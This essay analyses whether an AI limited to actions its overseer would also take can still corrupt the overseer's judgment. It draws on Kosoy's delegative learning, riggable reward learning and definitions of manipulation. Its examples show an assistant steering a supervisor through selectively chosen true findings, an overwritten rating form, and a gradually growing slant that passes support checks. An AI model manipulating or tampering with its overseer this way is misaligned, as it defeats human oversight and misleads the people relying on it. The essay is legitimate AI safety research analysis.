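# Can an AI shape its overseer's judgment using only actions the overseer would also take?

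## Overseers, ordinary actions and what counts as shaping judgment

An overseer is a person whose approval, advice or example guides an AI system. The familiar case is a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the chatbot's answers, a second program learns from those comparisons to predict what people will approve of, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers with high predicted approval. In other arrangements, the overseer corrects the system's work before it goes out, demonstrates a task for the system to copy, or gives advice when the system requests it. In all of these arrangements, the system's performance is measured by the overseer's judgment, so it can improve only by that standard.

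What overseers read can change their judgment, and much of what they read about an AI's work comes from the AI. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, point out that an agent able to manipulate its human teacher can thereby manipulate what it learns. If the agent learns and acts at the same time, the teacher's feedback becomes something else it can optimise.

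Some proposals for safe AI, such as delegative learning, try to keep the AI from shaping its overseer's judgment by allowing it only actions that the overseer might also take. They assume that nothing an overseer would ordinarily do can corrupt a sound overseer. This is somewhat plausible, since a supervisor has usually written and read reports for years without being corrupted, so one more report of the same sort should be harmless. Testing the assumption requires an exact definition of "ordinary action", which is easy to give, and also one of "shaping judgment", which is harder.

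### Policies and their support

A history is the record of everything a system has done and observed so far. A policy is a rule that gives, for each history, the probability of each possible next action. Armstrong and colleagues write this as P(a | h, π), the probability of action a after history h under policy π. People have policies in this sense too, even if nobody writes them down.

The support of a policy in a given situation is the set of actions to which the policy gives a probability above zero. An off-distribution action is one that the overseer would never, or almost never, take in that situation. Suppose an AI helps an overseer deal with customer complaints, with these made-up probabilities:

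| Next action, after a complaint arrives | Overseer's policy | AI's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Apologise and explain | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Offer a refund | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Pass the complaint to a manager | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Delete the complaint unread | 0 | 0 |

The AI never deletes a complaint, which would be off-distribution. It takes only actions within the overseer's support, meaning actions the overseer sometimes takes too. Yet anyone who watched it for a week would see that it behaves differently from the overseer, because it sends 90 of every 100 complaints to the manager and the overseer sends one. If the manager can handle only five a week, the AI will overload the manager, even though no reviewer would flag the action it uses.

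So requiring only that the overseer might take an action is much weaker than requiring that the overseer take it about as often as the AI does, and the gap grows with repetition. If each complaint is handled independently, the overseer passes ten in a row to the manager with probability 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion, while the AI does so about one time in three. The whole run still counts as within support because the overseer's probability is above zero.

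The words "almost never" don't help much. A cutoff of one in a thousand on single actions still allows the manager option. The same cutoff on whole runs forbids far too much, because even the overseer's most likely run over twenty complaints, which is twenty apologies, has a probability of about 0.00004. The AI's run is distinguished by how much more likely it is under the AI's policy than under the overseer's, which support does not measure.

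### A supervisor and her briefings

An assistant that writes regular briefings for a supervisor is a better test of judgment than complaints, where the overseer's opinions hardly matter. Suppose the supervisor has to decide whether a new filter makes a town's water safe to drink. The test results are mixed, and there are too many to fit in any one briefing. Every sentence the assistant writes is true, and the supervisor might have written it herself from the same file. The assistant doesn't threaten her, flatter her or forge tests. She reads each briefing, adjusts her confidence in the filter, and then approves the briefing or sends it back, and the assistant learns from her response. Her judgment therefore both settles the question about the water and trains the assistant, so a fault in it harms both the decision and the training.

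Influence, broadly, is any difference the assistant makes to what its overseer believes, wants or approves, so any useful briefing influences her. The assistant informs her when it passes on facts without working towards a particular verdict, and persuades her when it works towards one. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call persuasion rational when the persuader's goals are open, the evidence is relevant and trustworthy, and the other person is persuaded only if that evidence survives scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes honest arguments that leave people authentically endorsing their new beliefs.

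Definitions of manipulation vary. Akbulut and colleagues define it as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasizes concealment, defining manipulation as an AI covertly steering a user towards an objective that the user cannot see. Deception, the deliberate planting of false beliefs, is usually treated as a special case of manipulation. Coercion is different because it leaves a person's reasoning intact but takes away her options.

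Here, an overseer's judgment is corrupt when her advice or approval no longer tracks what it was supposed to track, whatever the cause. The supervisor's judgment is corrupt, for example, if she ends up approving favourable briefings whether or not the filter works. An honest assistant working from a bad file can corrupt her judgment, and manipulation that fails can leave it as sound as before.

There is some evidence that a manipulative process and a harmful result do not always occur together. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, some of whom discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. Counting suspicious phrases may therefore be a poor way to protect an overseer.

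Members of their control group never talked to the model and instead read cards that the researchers had picked to favour one option. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of conversation, but it puts one-sided selection into the baseline. The comparison therefore cannot measure the effect of selection by itself, which limits its relevance to the briefing assistant, since that assistant can only use selection.

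### Two identical briefings

Suppose two assistants work from the same file on the filter. The sampling assistant draws eight findings at random, and seven happen to favour the filter. The steering assistant chooses eight to produce the verdict "safe", including one mild objection to look balanced. The two briefings are identical word for word, so a supervisor who reads one cannot tell which assistant wrote it.

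Most people will feel that the steering assistant did something to her that the sampling assistant did not, but it is hard to say what.

The difference between the two briefings cannot be in the text, so a test of whether the supervisor might have written each sentence must give both the same result. Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that the same activity can be either a red herring or a useful reminder, and either playing on someone's emotions or moral persuasion, depending on the influencer's intent. On this account, an influencer acts manipulatively by trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the influencer considers ideal for that person. People can do this with true statements, as Iago sometimes does in *Othello*, or by staying silent, as when a charity collector doesn't mention how much of the money goes on salaries.

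This gives the expected answer about the steering assistant, provided that an assistant can have intentions. But it also implies, awkwardly, that a sincere influencer never manipulates, however mistaken, because the standard is the influencer's own view of the ideal. Noggle accepts this even for a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear, who is guilty of something else, possibly worse. By the same reasoning, an assistant whose training led it to treat every unfavourable test as irrelevant noise would not be manipulating anyone, though the supervisor would end up just as wrong about the water. Noggle likes that on this account the actor can always tell whether an act was manipulative. Outsiders usually can't, so Noggle recommends that people examine their own hearts. This offers little reassurance about an AI, because it is doubtful whether its training produced anything like a reliable conscience.

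The outcome of this briefing does not distinguish the assistants either, because the reader reads the same words and ends up with the same belief in each case. If the filter is useless, the sampling assistant misled her just as badly, through bad luck.

The two assistants differ in what they would have written from another file. If the file were full of damning test results, the sampling assistant would usually write a damning briefing, but the steering assistant would still write a favourable one as long as it could find eight suitable findings. The supervisor's opinions therefore depend on the water when the briefings are sampled, and on the assistant's aim when they are steered. This difference lies in the policy that produced the text and only shows up in comparisons across cases, so nobody can find the problem by reading one briefing more carefully. That fits the definition of corruption,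 since whether a judgment tracks the truth depends on how it would have varied had the truth been different.

Every briefing has to leave something out, so a defender of the steering assistant might argue that selection can't be an offence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) discusses a similar argument: a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, so deliberately choosing between them can't be manipulative. The entry answers with a crowded subway car in which passengers cannot help bumping into each other. One of them, Jones, uses the crush to knock a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Jones is still to blame, even though some bumping was inevitable. Apart from blame, an overseer has reason to care because deliberate omissions would keep pushing its judgment in the same direction, while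 accidental ones would not.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest attempt to break manipulation by AI into measurable parts. It focuses on systems that learn to manipulate even though no designer wanted them to. Carroll, Chan and colleagues acknowledge from the start that a manipulator may say only true things, such as mentioning recent crashes to keep someone off a plane. They identify four criteria, which they present as axes along which definitions of manipulation vary.

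A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. Researchers can find incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph of the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the rewards. If a path runs from the system's action through some variable to its reward, the system has an incentive to control that variable. When the supervisor's approval is the reward and her confidence in the filter affects her approval, a path runs through her beliefs. This incentive comes from the training set-up, so if both assistants had been trained the same way, both would have it, though only one of them acts on it. To establish the incentive, researchers also need to know the whole set-up, including the training data, because a language model can learn manipulative habits from novels and web pages without being rewarded for them.

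Intent does separate the two assistants. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. They review a formal version by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which requires that the system had alternatives and that none of them scored better by its own world model and utility function. Applying this definition requires access to both, and in a language model they are implicit. A more practical test is to change the circumstances, as in the swapped file example, and see whether the assistant adjusts its behaviour to keep its influence over the supervisor. If it does, planning is a reasonable explanation.

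Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it, because someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she doesn't. The supervisor knows that an AI wrote her briefing, but with either assistant she doesn't know how it chose the findings. She presumably takes them for a fair sample, and only one of the assistants gave her one. Measuring covertness therefore requires knowing what the reader believes as well as what the system did, and asking her is unreliable because the question can prompt her to say yes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the difficulty that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure look like manipulation even though the people subjected to them notice them.

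On one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. The two briefings have identical effects, so they are equally harmful or equally harmless when measured against the same baseline. But choosing that baseline is difficult. The supervisor's earlier state doesn't work as a baseline because people change anyway, often for the better. A baseline of "no system" is ambiguous. For a news feed, it could mean a random order, newest first, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. For the supervisor, it could mean no briefing, and compared with that, even a slanted briefing may leave her better informed.

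Some researchers avoid these difficulties by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that a program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more would then count as manipulative, even though it has to influence pupils to be useful.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues study a learning process without referring to minds or motives. A learning process is a rule that takes everything that has happened and returns a probability for each reward function the agent might adopt. Their example is a child who cannot decide between banking and medicine. The child must ask either the mother or the father, and adopts whatever that parent says. The banker's reward function gives 10 for success as a banker, and the doctor's gives 1 for success as a doctor.

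A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment alone fix the reward function and the agent's actions merely reveal those facts. In symbols, there has to be a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment μ, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ), summed over all environments μ.

Here ρ is the learning process, R is a reward function, h is the complete history, and ξ is the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns to possible environments before it acts. A process is unriggable if the average of the reward functions the agent might learn, weighted by the probability it gives each, is the same whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

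Suppose the child asks the mother and hears "banker". Whether this harmless question can influence or rig the learning process depends on the prior over the parents' answers. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because either parent would have revealed the same fact. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, since each parent says "banker" half the time. It is still influenceable, because in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", η would have to make banking right for the mother's answer to settle the matter and medicine right for the father's answer to settle it, and no rule can do both. If the child knows in advance that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

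An agent in a riggable process will accept a penalty to rig it. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, the child still asks her and gets 9 instead of 1, even though both reward functions count the penalty. In one of the paper's simulations, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", so it asks neither. It stays officially undecided, takes the banker's money and credits itself with 4.9, although it has earned −0.1 by the correct reward function. Making the process unriggable does not fully prevent manipulation either. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a chess program plays, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. If it can swap the two reward functions before the toss, each still comes up half the time, but the program is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

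In the briefings, the supervisor's verdict corresponds to the parent's answer, and the choice of findings corresponds to the choice of parent. If every possible selection would lead her to the same verdict, the assistant can only discover what she thinks. If it can foresee that one selection yields "safe" and another "unsafe", the process is riggable, and the assistant can rig it with ordinary sentences. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the supervisor would have concluded from briefings she never received, and what the assistant could foresee. Even that knowledge only shows whether the process is riggable, not whether the assistant rigged it. The sampling assistant works inside the same riggable process as the steering assistant but doesn't rig it. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable,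 and learning under an overseer fits that description fairly well.

### When the AI's actions change the judge

In all of this the supervisor stays the same, and only what she hears varies. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the supervisor change too. The usual mathematical model of an acting AI, the Markov decision process, has states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and one fixed reward function. The paper's dynamic-reward version adds θ, the human's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she evaluates things. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability that action a leads to a new state of the world s′ and a new cognitive state θ′. An action can therefore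 change the reward function that scores the next action.

They illustrate this with Bob, whose AI can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Bob currently gives being left alone a score of 10 and the conspiracy theories −100, but once converted he would give them 100. Suppose the AI maximises the sum of Bob's scores over all steps. Over two steps, leaving him alone totals 20, while converting him totals −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, so the AI converts him.

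Carroll, Foote and colleagues define influence by comparison with an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing. A policy influences the person if the probabilities of the different paths that θ might take differ from those under inaction. This definition is precise and deliberately neutral. To show why it has to be neutral, they offer a second case that is mathematically identical to Bob's. Diana is slumped on the couch with her phone and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she is up and energetic, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people who are appalled on Bob's behalf would nudge Diana. No rule based only on the mathematics can treat the two cases differently, so somebody has to decide which version of the person has the authority to judge.

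That decision would be easier if one could see θ. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the cover photos. A system that records only clicks can't distinguish them, so if it recommends an article on federal politics, it will be wrong about one of them. Similarly, a supervisor might approve a briefing because she checked it or because she has grown fond of good news about the filter, and the log entry would be the same in either case.

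The neutral definition also needs an inaction policy, and silence is an odd choice for an assistant whose job is to write briefings. Compared with silence, both the sampling assistant and the steering assistant influence the supervisor, as would any useful assistant. A better comparison might be with the briefings she would have written herself from the same files. This standard is imperfect, since a supervisor with a weakness for good news will show it in her own briefings too. But over many files it would expose the steering assistant, which would favour the filter far more often than she does. Checking only whether she might have written each sentence would miss this pattern, however many files were checked.

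## The assumption that corrupting an overseer takes an action the overseer would never take

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, stated this assumption precisely in a paper and a series of posts between 2017 and 2019. The work began with a different worry, that an agent learning by trial and error can make mistakes it cannot undo. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two states. The agent earns a reward of 1 in every round as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it moves to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In another world, a and b trade places. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can only find out by taking an action that might leave it with zero reward forever, so no algorithm does well in both.

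Kosoy calls the inescapable state a trap. Most theories of learning assume there are no traps or let the learner start over after each attempt, and neither approach helps much with surgery or a spacecraft. Kosoy instead gives the agent an advisor, an overseer who already knows roughly which actions to avoid and guides the agent by example.

### When the agent asks for help

In each round, the agent either chooses an action itself or delegates the choice to the advisor. The advisor's action affects the world exactly as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the action and the resulting state.

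The agent begins with a finite list of N hypotheses, which it treats as equally likely. Each one pairs a guess about how the world responds to actions with a guess about the advisor's policy. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. At the start of each stretch of rounds, the agent draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
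2. Before each action, it goes through every hypothesis still on the list. If any of them gives the advisor a zero probability of taking that action in that state, the agent delegates.
3. After each round, it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's choice.
4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If it discards the one it was following, it takes only actions that pass the check in step 2 until the stretch ends, and delegates when there are none.

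An action therefore counts as safe when, under every surviving hypothesis, the advisor takes it at least sometimes. The agent infers that such an action is harmless without considering its effects, and this inference is reliable only if the advisor never takes a harmful action.

Discarding hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks. Otherwise, a single far-fetched hypothesis could keep it delegating for a very long time. But there is a small chance, at most η(N − 1), that the agent discards the true hypothesis.

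The proof requires the advisor to be what Kosoy calls sane. A sane advisor never takes an action that is a trap, meaning one that lowers the best attainable long-run reward. In every state, it also takes at least one of the best actions with a probability above some small number ε. Its choices can otherwise be quite mediocre.

The agent gives a reward n rounds ahead weight γⁿ, where γ is just below 1, so later rewards count for less and its effective planning horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Regret is the gap between the agent's expected total reward and that of the best possible policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Kosoy proved that, for suitable choices of η and the length of a stretch, regret shrinks at least as fast as (1 − γ)^¼, while the typical number of delegations grows no faster than (1 − γ)^−¼. Making the horizon ten thousand times longer cuts the bound on regret to a tenth and raises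 the bound on delegations only tenfold.

The agent delegates so few times because it learns something from each delegation. It typically delegates when it assigns a probability of at least η to the advisor taking some action more than a fraction ε of the time, and at least η to the advisor never taking that action. Watching the advisor helps the agent learn which is true. The agent starts with only ln N of uncertainty, so it runs out of such cases after roughly ln N/(ηε) delegations.

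### Corrupt states and infinite losses

In this work, a corrupt state is one where the advisor is no longer a reliable guide. Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists several ways this can happen with a human operator: someone sabotages the channel that carries the operator's data to the AI, manipulates the operator, or replaces the operator. The agents in that post never observe their own reward and have to learn what is good by watching the advisor, so a corrupt advisor can badly mislead them.

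Kosoy treats corruption as another kind of trap. In the simplest version, the designer replaces the corrupt states in each hypothesis with an inescapable state whose reward is zero, then runs the ordinary algorithm. The agent therefore gives no weight to ratings in a corrupt state, however high they are.

The agent still has to find out which actions lead to corruption without trying them, and for this it relies on the advisor's reluctance. Kosoy's *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* (2017) gives the probability that the advisor takes action a as

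P(a) = exp(−β · L(a)) · P(a*),

where a* is the advisor's likeliest action, L(a) is the loss that the advisor's reluctance implies, and β measures how sharply the advisor's choices respond to such losses. An action with L = 0 is as likely as a*. With β = 5, an action with L = 1 is about 150 times less likely. An action with an infinite loss has probability exp(−∞), which is zero, so the advisor never takes it.

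The advisor can misjudge individual actions, as long as the implied losses along any course of action add up to at least the losses that really occur. Later losses count less, and any shortfall must vanish as the horizon grows. Corruption threatens this condition because a corrupt advisor may do terrible things and so imply no loss. Kosoy therefore requires an infinite implied loss somewhere on every path into a corrupt state, since one infinite term covers any losses that follow. This requirement, called the support assumption, means that nobody can corrupt the advisor without at some point taking an action the advisor never takes.

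Suppose the advisor meets this condition under every hypothesis on a finite or countable list, and β grows faster than t^⅔, where t is the planning horizon. Kosoy proved that there is then a policy whose expected reward approaches the best possible as t grows, whichever hypothesis is true. In a toy case that Kosoy worked through with a reader, one action is a trap, another earns nothing and a third earns 1. The advisor must avoid the trap almost perfectly but needs to prefer the third action only slightly, so it may earn little more than half the available reward. The agent delegates for about t^⅔ rounds, then repeats the action the advisor chose most often and earns nearly the full reward.

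*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, which Kosoy posted in October 2017, extends the treatment of corruption to agents that do observe their reward. It requires that the advisor's actions never lead from a sound state to a corrupt one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2019), describes the result as a guarantee that, under the stated assumptions, nobody corrupts the agent's reward or advice channel. The same protection from traps covers harmful changes the agent might make to itself.

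### A supervisor and two scripts

Suppose the assistant who writes briefings on the water filter finds two scripts, A and B, on the office server. One lays out the test results clearly. The other overwrites the form the supervisor uses to rate the briefings, so that every later rating is perfect. The supervisor knows which script is which, but the assistant doesn't.

There are four states. Start has a reward of 0, Dull (the last briefing was usable but tedious) has 0.4, Clear has 0.8, and Corrupt has 0 and no way out. The same three actions are available in every state except Corrupt, with the same effects each time. The assistant has two hypotheses:

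| Action | Result under hypothesis 1 | Supervisor's probability | Result under hypothesis 2 | Supervisor's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a plain list | Dull | 0.8 | Dull | 0.8 |
| Run script A | Clear | 0.2 | Corrupt | 0 |
| Run script B | Corrupt | 0 | Clear | 0.2 |

The supervisor is sane under both hypotheses because she never runs the corrupting script, loses only one round to a dull briefing, and, if ε is 0.05, runs the good script often enough.

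Suppose hypothesis 1 is true. Whichever hypothesis the assistant draws, the best policy is to run a script that the supervisor would never run under the other hypothesis, so the assistant delegates. Four times in five, the supervisor sends a plain list, which was equally likely under both hypotheses, and the assistant learns nothing. The first time she runs script A, the probability of hypothesis 2 drops to zero, and the assistant runs script A itself from then on. This takes five delegations on average, including four plain lists, so the assistant loses about 1.6 units of reward in total, however long it works. It ends up earning 0.8 a round, while the supervisor alone would average 0.48, and it never runs script B.

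We can now add an action that the supervisor sometimes takes too. She opens one briefing in ten with a page of favourable highlights, and sends plain lists 70 per cent of the time instead of 80. The highlights usually lead to a fifth state, Delighted, with a reward of 1. But one time in a hundred they lead to Corrupt, because she has become so used to good news that she approves favourable briefings whether or not the filter works.

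The theorem requires a sane advisor under every hypothesis, so the highlights must be harmless under both hypotheses. The best policy under either is now to open every briefing with highlights. The check allows this because, under both hypotheses, the supervisor sometimes does the same, and the assistant never delegates. After 300 briefings, the chance that the supervisor is still sound is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If she had written them all herself, it would have been 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent.

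The proof fails at one step. Kosoy argues that the agent acts alone only within the true advisor's support, and that this support contains only actions that preserve long-run value. The agent's actions must therefore preserve long-run value, so its mistakes can lose some reward but can't reduce the long-run reward it can still attain. With the highlights, the assistant stays within the support, but the support now contains an action that lowers the best attainable long-run reward from 0.8 to an average of 0.792 each time. These losses compound, and the regret bound no longer follows. Delegating more often wouldn't restore the bound, because the supervisor's own highlights carry the same risk.

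Adding the truth to the list, as a third hypothesis under which the highlights sometimes corrupt the supervisor, would not help either. The assistant would still use them whenever it drew one of the innocent hypotheses, and the highlights would still pass the check, because the supervisor uses them under all three. Each uneventful briefing would also make the innocent hypotheses slightly more probable.

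### The argument in premises

Without the mathematics, and starting from a sound overseer, the argument is:

1. The AI takes only actions within the overseer's support.
2. The AI knows that support well enough to stay within it.
3. No action within the support turns a sound overseer into a corrupted one.
4. Therefore, the overseer stays sound, however long the AI acts.

If no single step can corrupt a sound overseer, no number of steps can. The argument is therefore valid, and anyone who doubts its conclusion has to doubt a premise.

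### What the limit rules out

An AI confined to its supervisor's support won't take actions such as threatening her, forging her ratings or cutting the line that carries her feedback, because she wouldn't do these things to herself. The AI can still be useful within this limit. The assistant with the two scripts outperformed the supervisor by doing every time what she did on her better days.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had written about Kosoy's work, worried that a capable AI would find a harmful plan that nobody had thought to block. For example, an AI that had learned to maximise paperclips might build a complicated gadget that the advisor didn't recognise as a self-replicating nanorobot. Kosoy replied that an advisor wouldn't do something weird and complicated without understanding it, so the AI couldn't either. To allow ambitious plans, Kosoy imagined an advisor who keeps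 a diary and acts on a complicated plan only after writing out the reasoning in it. The AI would then have to explain its plans in the diary too, in terms that the advisor might have used and would find convincing. Shah thought this seemed good.

Shah also asked whether the method gave any safety beyond what people would get by reviewing everything the AI does. Kosoy answered that the current version was more or less a less laborious form of such a review, but that one should imagine a rather conservative reviewer. Reviewers are good at stopping things that look wrong, such as the nanorobot once the AI has to explain it, but a page of highlights never looks wrong.

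### Whether the AI can know the support

To take only actions the overseer might take, the AI has to predict what she might do in situations where nobody has watched her. Kosoy's agent doesn't need to have seen the advisor take the same action in the same state, because each hypothesis covers every state, so evidence from one state bears on the others.

This also gives some protection from what Kosoy calls malign hypotheses, which contain an agent of their own. Such an agent might predict everything correctly until a critical moment and then mislead the AI into a catastrophe. But its predictions would then conflict with those of the other hypotheses, so the AI would delegate to the advisor, whose choice would count as evidence against the malign hypothesis.

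Shah objected that this requires the right hypotheses to be on the list, and that finding them seemed to be the main difficulty. Kosoy replied that the list should ultimately resemble a universal prior, which covers all computable hypotheses and gives simpler ones more weight. Kosoy added that an AI clever enough to be dangerous needs sophisticated models of people anyway, so modelling the advisor shouldn't make its task much harder. Shah suspected that far more hypotheses would produce capable behaviour than behaviour that was both capable and safe.

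The theorem gives Shah some support. Its worst-case bound on regret contains a factor of N^1.5, which is 1,000 for a list of only a hundred hypotheses. Since regret can't exceed 1, the bound rules nothing out until (1 − γ)^¼ falls below a thousandth. That takes a horizon of more than a trillion rounds, even ignoring the bound's other factors. The agent may do far better than the bound, as the assistant did with its five delegations. But the theorem is very little reassurance about a real overseer, who would need a much longer list.

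It is also hard to tell "never" from "rarely". A supervisor who has written a thousand briefings without leaving out a failed test might still leave one out in one briefing per thousand. At that rate, she would have more than a one-in-three chance of writing a thousand briefings with no omissions. The AI can learn roughly what she tends to do, but to know which actions she would never take, it would have to know the rarest things she does.

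### Whether ordinary actions are harmless

The overseer's long, sound record is still the best evidence that actions she would also take don't corrupt her judgment. If her own ordinary conduct could ruin her judgment, she would be a poor guide with or without an AI.

Kosoy never presented the assumption as realistic. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* requires the advisor to behave as if corruption would turn the agent into the worst possible one, a requirement the paper calls "much too strong". *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* relaxes other demands on the advisor but concedes that its treatment of corruption is unrealistic for humans. It adds that the method can't yet be a model for preventing catastrophes with AI, because it assumes an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe. MIRI mentions a further variant that allows the agent to mitigate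 catastrophes that the advisor couldn't.

Another difficulty is that real corruption comes in degrees. Kosoy suggested to Shah that the real objection might be that the advisor avoids most corruption, but not all of it and not every time. Shah said this was closer to the objection but not exactly it.

Kosoy's *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* had already modelled partial corruption, in which an advisor underrates each loss by at most δ rather than behaving arbitrarily. The advisor must be more reluctant to enter corruption than the losses at that stage justify, and this extra reluctance must be at least as large as the sum of all the later underratings. For example, if corruption begins at the start of a 1,000-round horizon and δ = 0.001, the later underratings add up to about 1. With β = 100, the advisor must then take the corrupting step about e¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10⁴³) times less often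 than its favourite action.

This is an improvement, since it no longer requires a probability of exactly zero. But it still requires the advisor's probability of taking each corrupting step to fall exponentially as the lasting damage grows. Nothing ensures this for ordinary writing, because people avoid only the dangers they recognise. The supervisor opens one briefing in ten with highlights because she sees no harm in them.

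Kosoy conceded the most important case to Shah without being pressed. The diary partly defends against manipulation, because its explanations have to be ones the advisor could produce. But the AI could write down every argument the advisor could have come up with for a position, and none of the arguments against it. Kosoy called the defence insufficient in itself and hoped to strengthen it with a form of debate.

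The concession is hard to limit. A limit on actions stops threats and tampering because they take unusual actions. It doesn't stop one-sided argument, which takes only usual actions in unusual proportions, as when the AI sent nearly every complaint to the manager. In notes on another scheme, Kosoy suggested analysing the problem by treating every argument as a piece of evidence and a biased set of arguments as selective evidence.

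### A chain of small steps

The set of actions the supervisor might take depends on the situation, which the AI helps to create. Suppose she drafts each briefing by revising the last one, and each briefing has a slant in the filter's favour, measured from 0 upwards. In each revision, she raises the slant by one notch with probability 0.1 and, if it is above 0, lowers it by one notch with probability 0.3. Otherwise, she leaves it unchanged.

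She would never jump from a neutral briefing to a slant of 5. An AI that takes only actions she might take can reach that slant in five briefings and then stay there, because she also sometimes leaves the slant unchanged. On her own, she would spend about 0.4 per cent of her time at 5 or above.

Kosoy's proof covers this case because it assumes the advisor is sane in every sound state, including those that only an AI would bring about. The assumption therefore applies at each step in the chain. But that makes it a claim about how the overseer would behave in situations she has never been in, so her past behavior is no longer much evidence for it.

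Another critic raised a similar point with Kosoy, using the example of an AI carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor while its advisor doesn't understand how reactors work. Kosoy agreed that an advisor who acts sanely alone might not do so alongside an AI. Even if the AI behaved exactly like the advisor, its reasoning would be hidden from the advisor, who couldn't take over halfway and continue with the same policy. Kosoy again answered with the diary. The advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of reactors, so the AI wouldn't either. This answer works for reactors but is less help with slant, where the problem is a series of slanted entries in the diary itself.

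If corruption is gradual, the chain also has no good cutoff between a sound overseer and a corrupt one. Suppose the overseer is sound at a slant of 4 and corrupt at 5. The assumption then requires that she never go from 4 to 5, although she does so as readily as she goes from 0 to 1. Any other cutoff has the same problem.

Kosoy constructed a decision problem in which small errors of this sort make the method fail. The agent takes actions a and b as often as it likes, until it commits by taking action c. After that, its rewards are proportional to the share of a's among its earlier actions in one possible world, or the share of b's in the other. A sane advisor may toss a coin between a and b, because one wrong choice loses only about one round's reward. The two worlds and their advisors look identical until the agent commits, and it can't change the shares afterwards, so it can't be sure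 of more than half the reward.

Kosoy concluded that delegative learning with a merely sane advisor cannot work in arbitrary environments, though the theorem for finite environments still holds. An overseer who judges a filter from a year of briefings is uncomfortably similar to an environment that counts a's and b's.

### The same words from someone better informed

In Kosoy's model, an action has the same effect no matter who takes it. This is true of a script but not of a briefing, because a briefing's effect depends on what its reader already knows.

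Suppose the supervisor has read the whole file and writes that the March samples were clean. Her own sentence can't mislead her, because she knows that the April samples weren't. But the same sentence can mislead her if the assistant sends it before she has opened the file. Her habit of writing such sentences when she has the information doesn't show how they affect her when she lacks it.

A defender of the assumption could include the supervisor's knowledge in the state, so that she is in different states before and after reading the file. But a supervisor who hasn't read the file doesn't write briefings about it, so her support in that state contains hardly any briefings, and the assistant couldn't do its job. The designer would have to use her habits from the state in which she has read the file, and would need to justify doing so.

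It would be better to look at how she writes to colleagues who haven't read the file. If their judgment has stayed sound, that is relevant evidence. But she usually had only a vague idea of how each sentence would affect them, and she left things out for various reasons, such as being in a hurry. An AI that has seen hundreds of her responses can pick, from everything she might have written, the sentences most likely to sway her, whereas her colleagues read sentences that nobody had selected this way.

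### Where the programme stands

Kosoy has moved on from the support assumption without showing that it holds for human overseers. A softer version already appears in the exchange with Shah, and it would limit how much more likely the AI can be than the advisor to take an action. Kosoy later said that the support is "not really the important part", because some sequences of actions are possible but extremely unlikely.

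*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of the wider research programme, still lists traps as an open problem. One proposal is to give the agent a policy that designers already know to be safe, or some known safe actions in every state, and let it discover more safe actions by exploring from there. Like delegative learning, this needs a safe starting point. Kosoy adds that an agent with a rich set of hypotheses can at best discover safe actions approximately.

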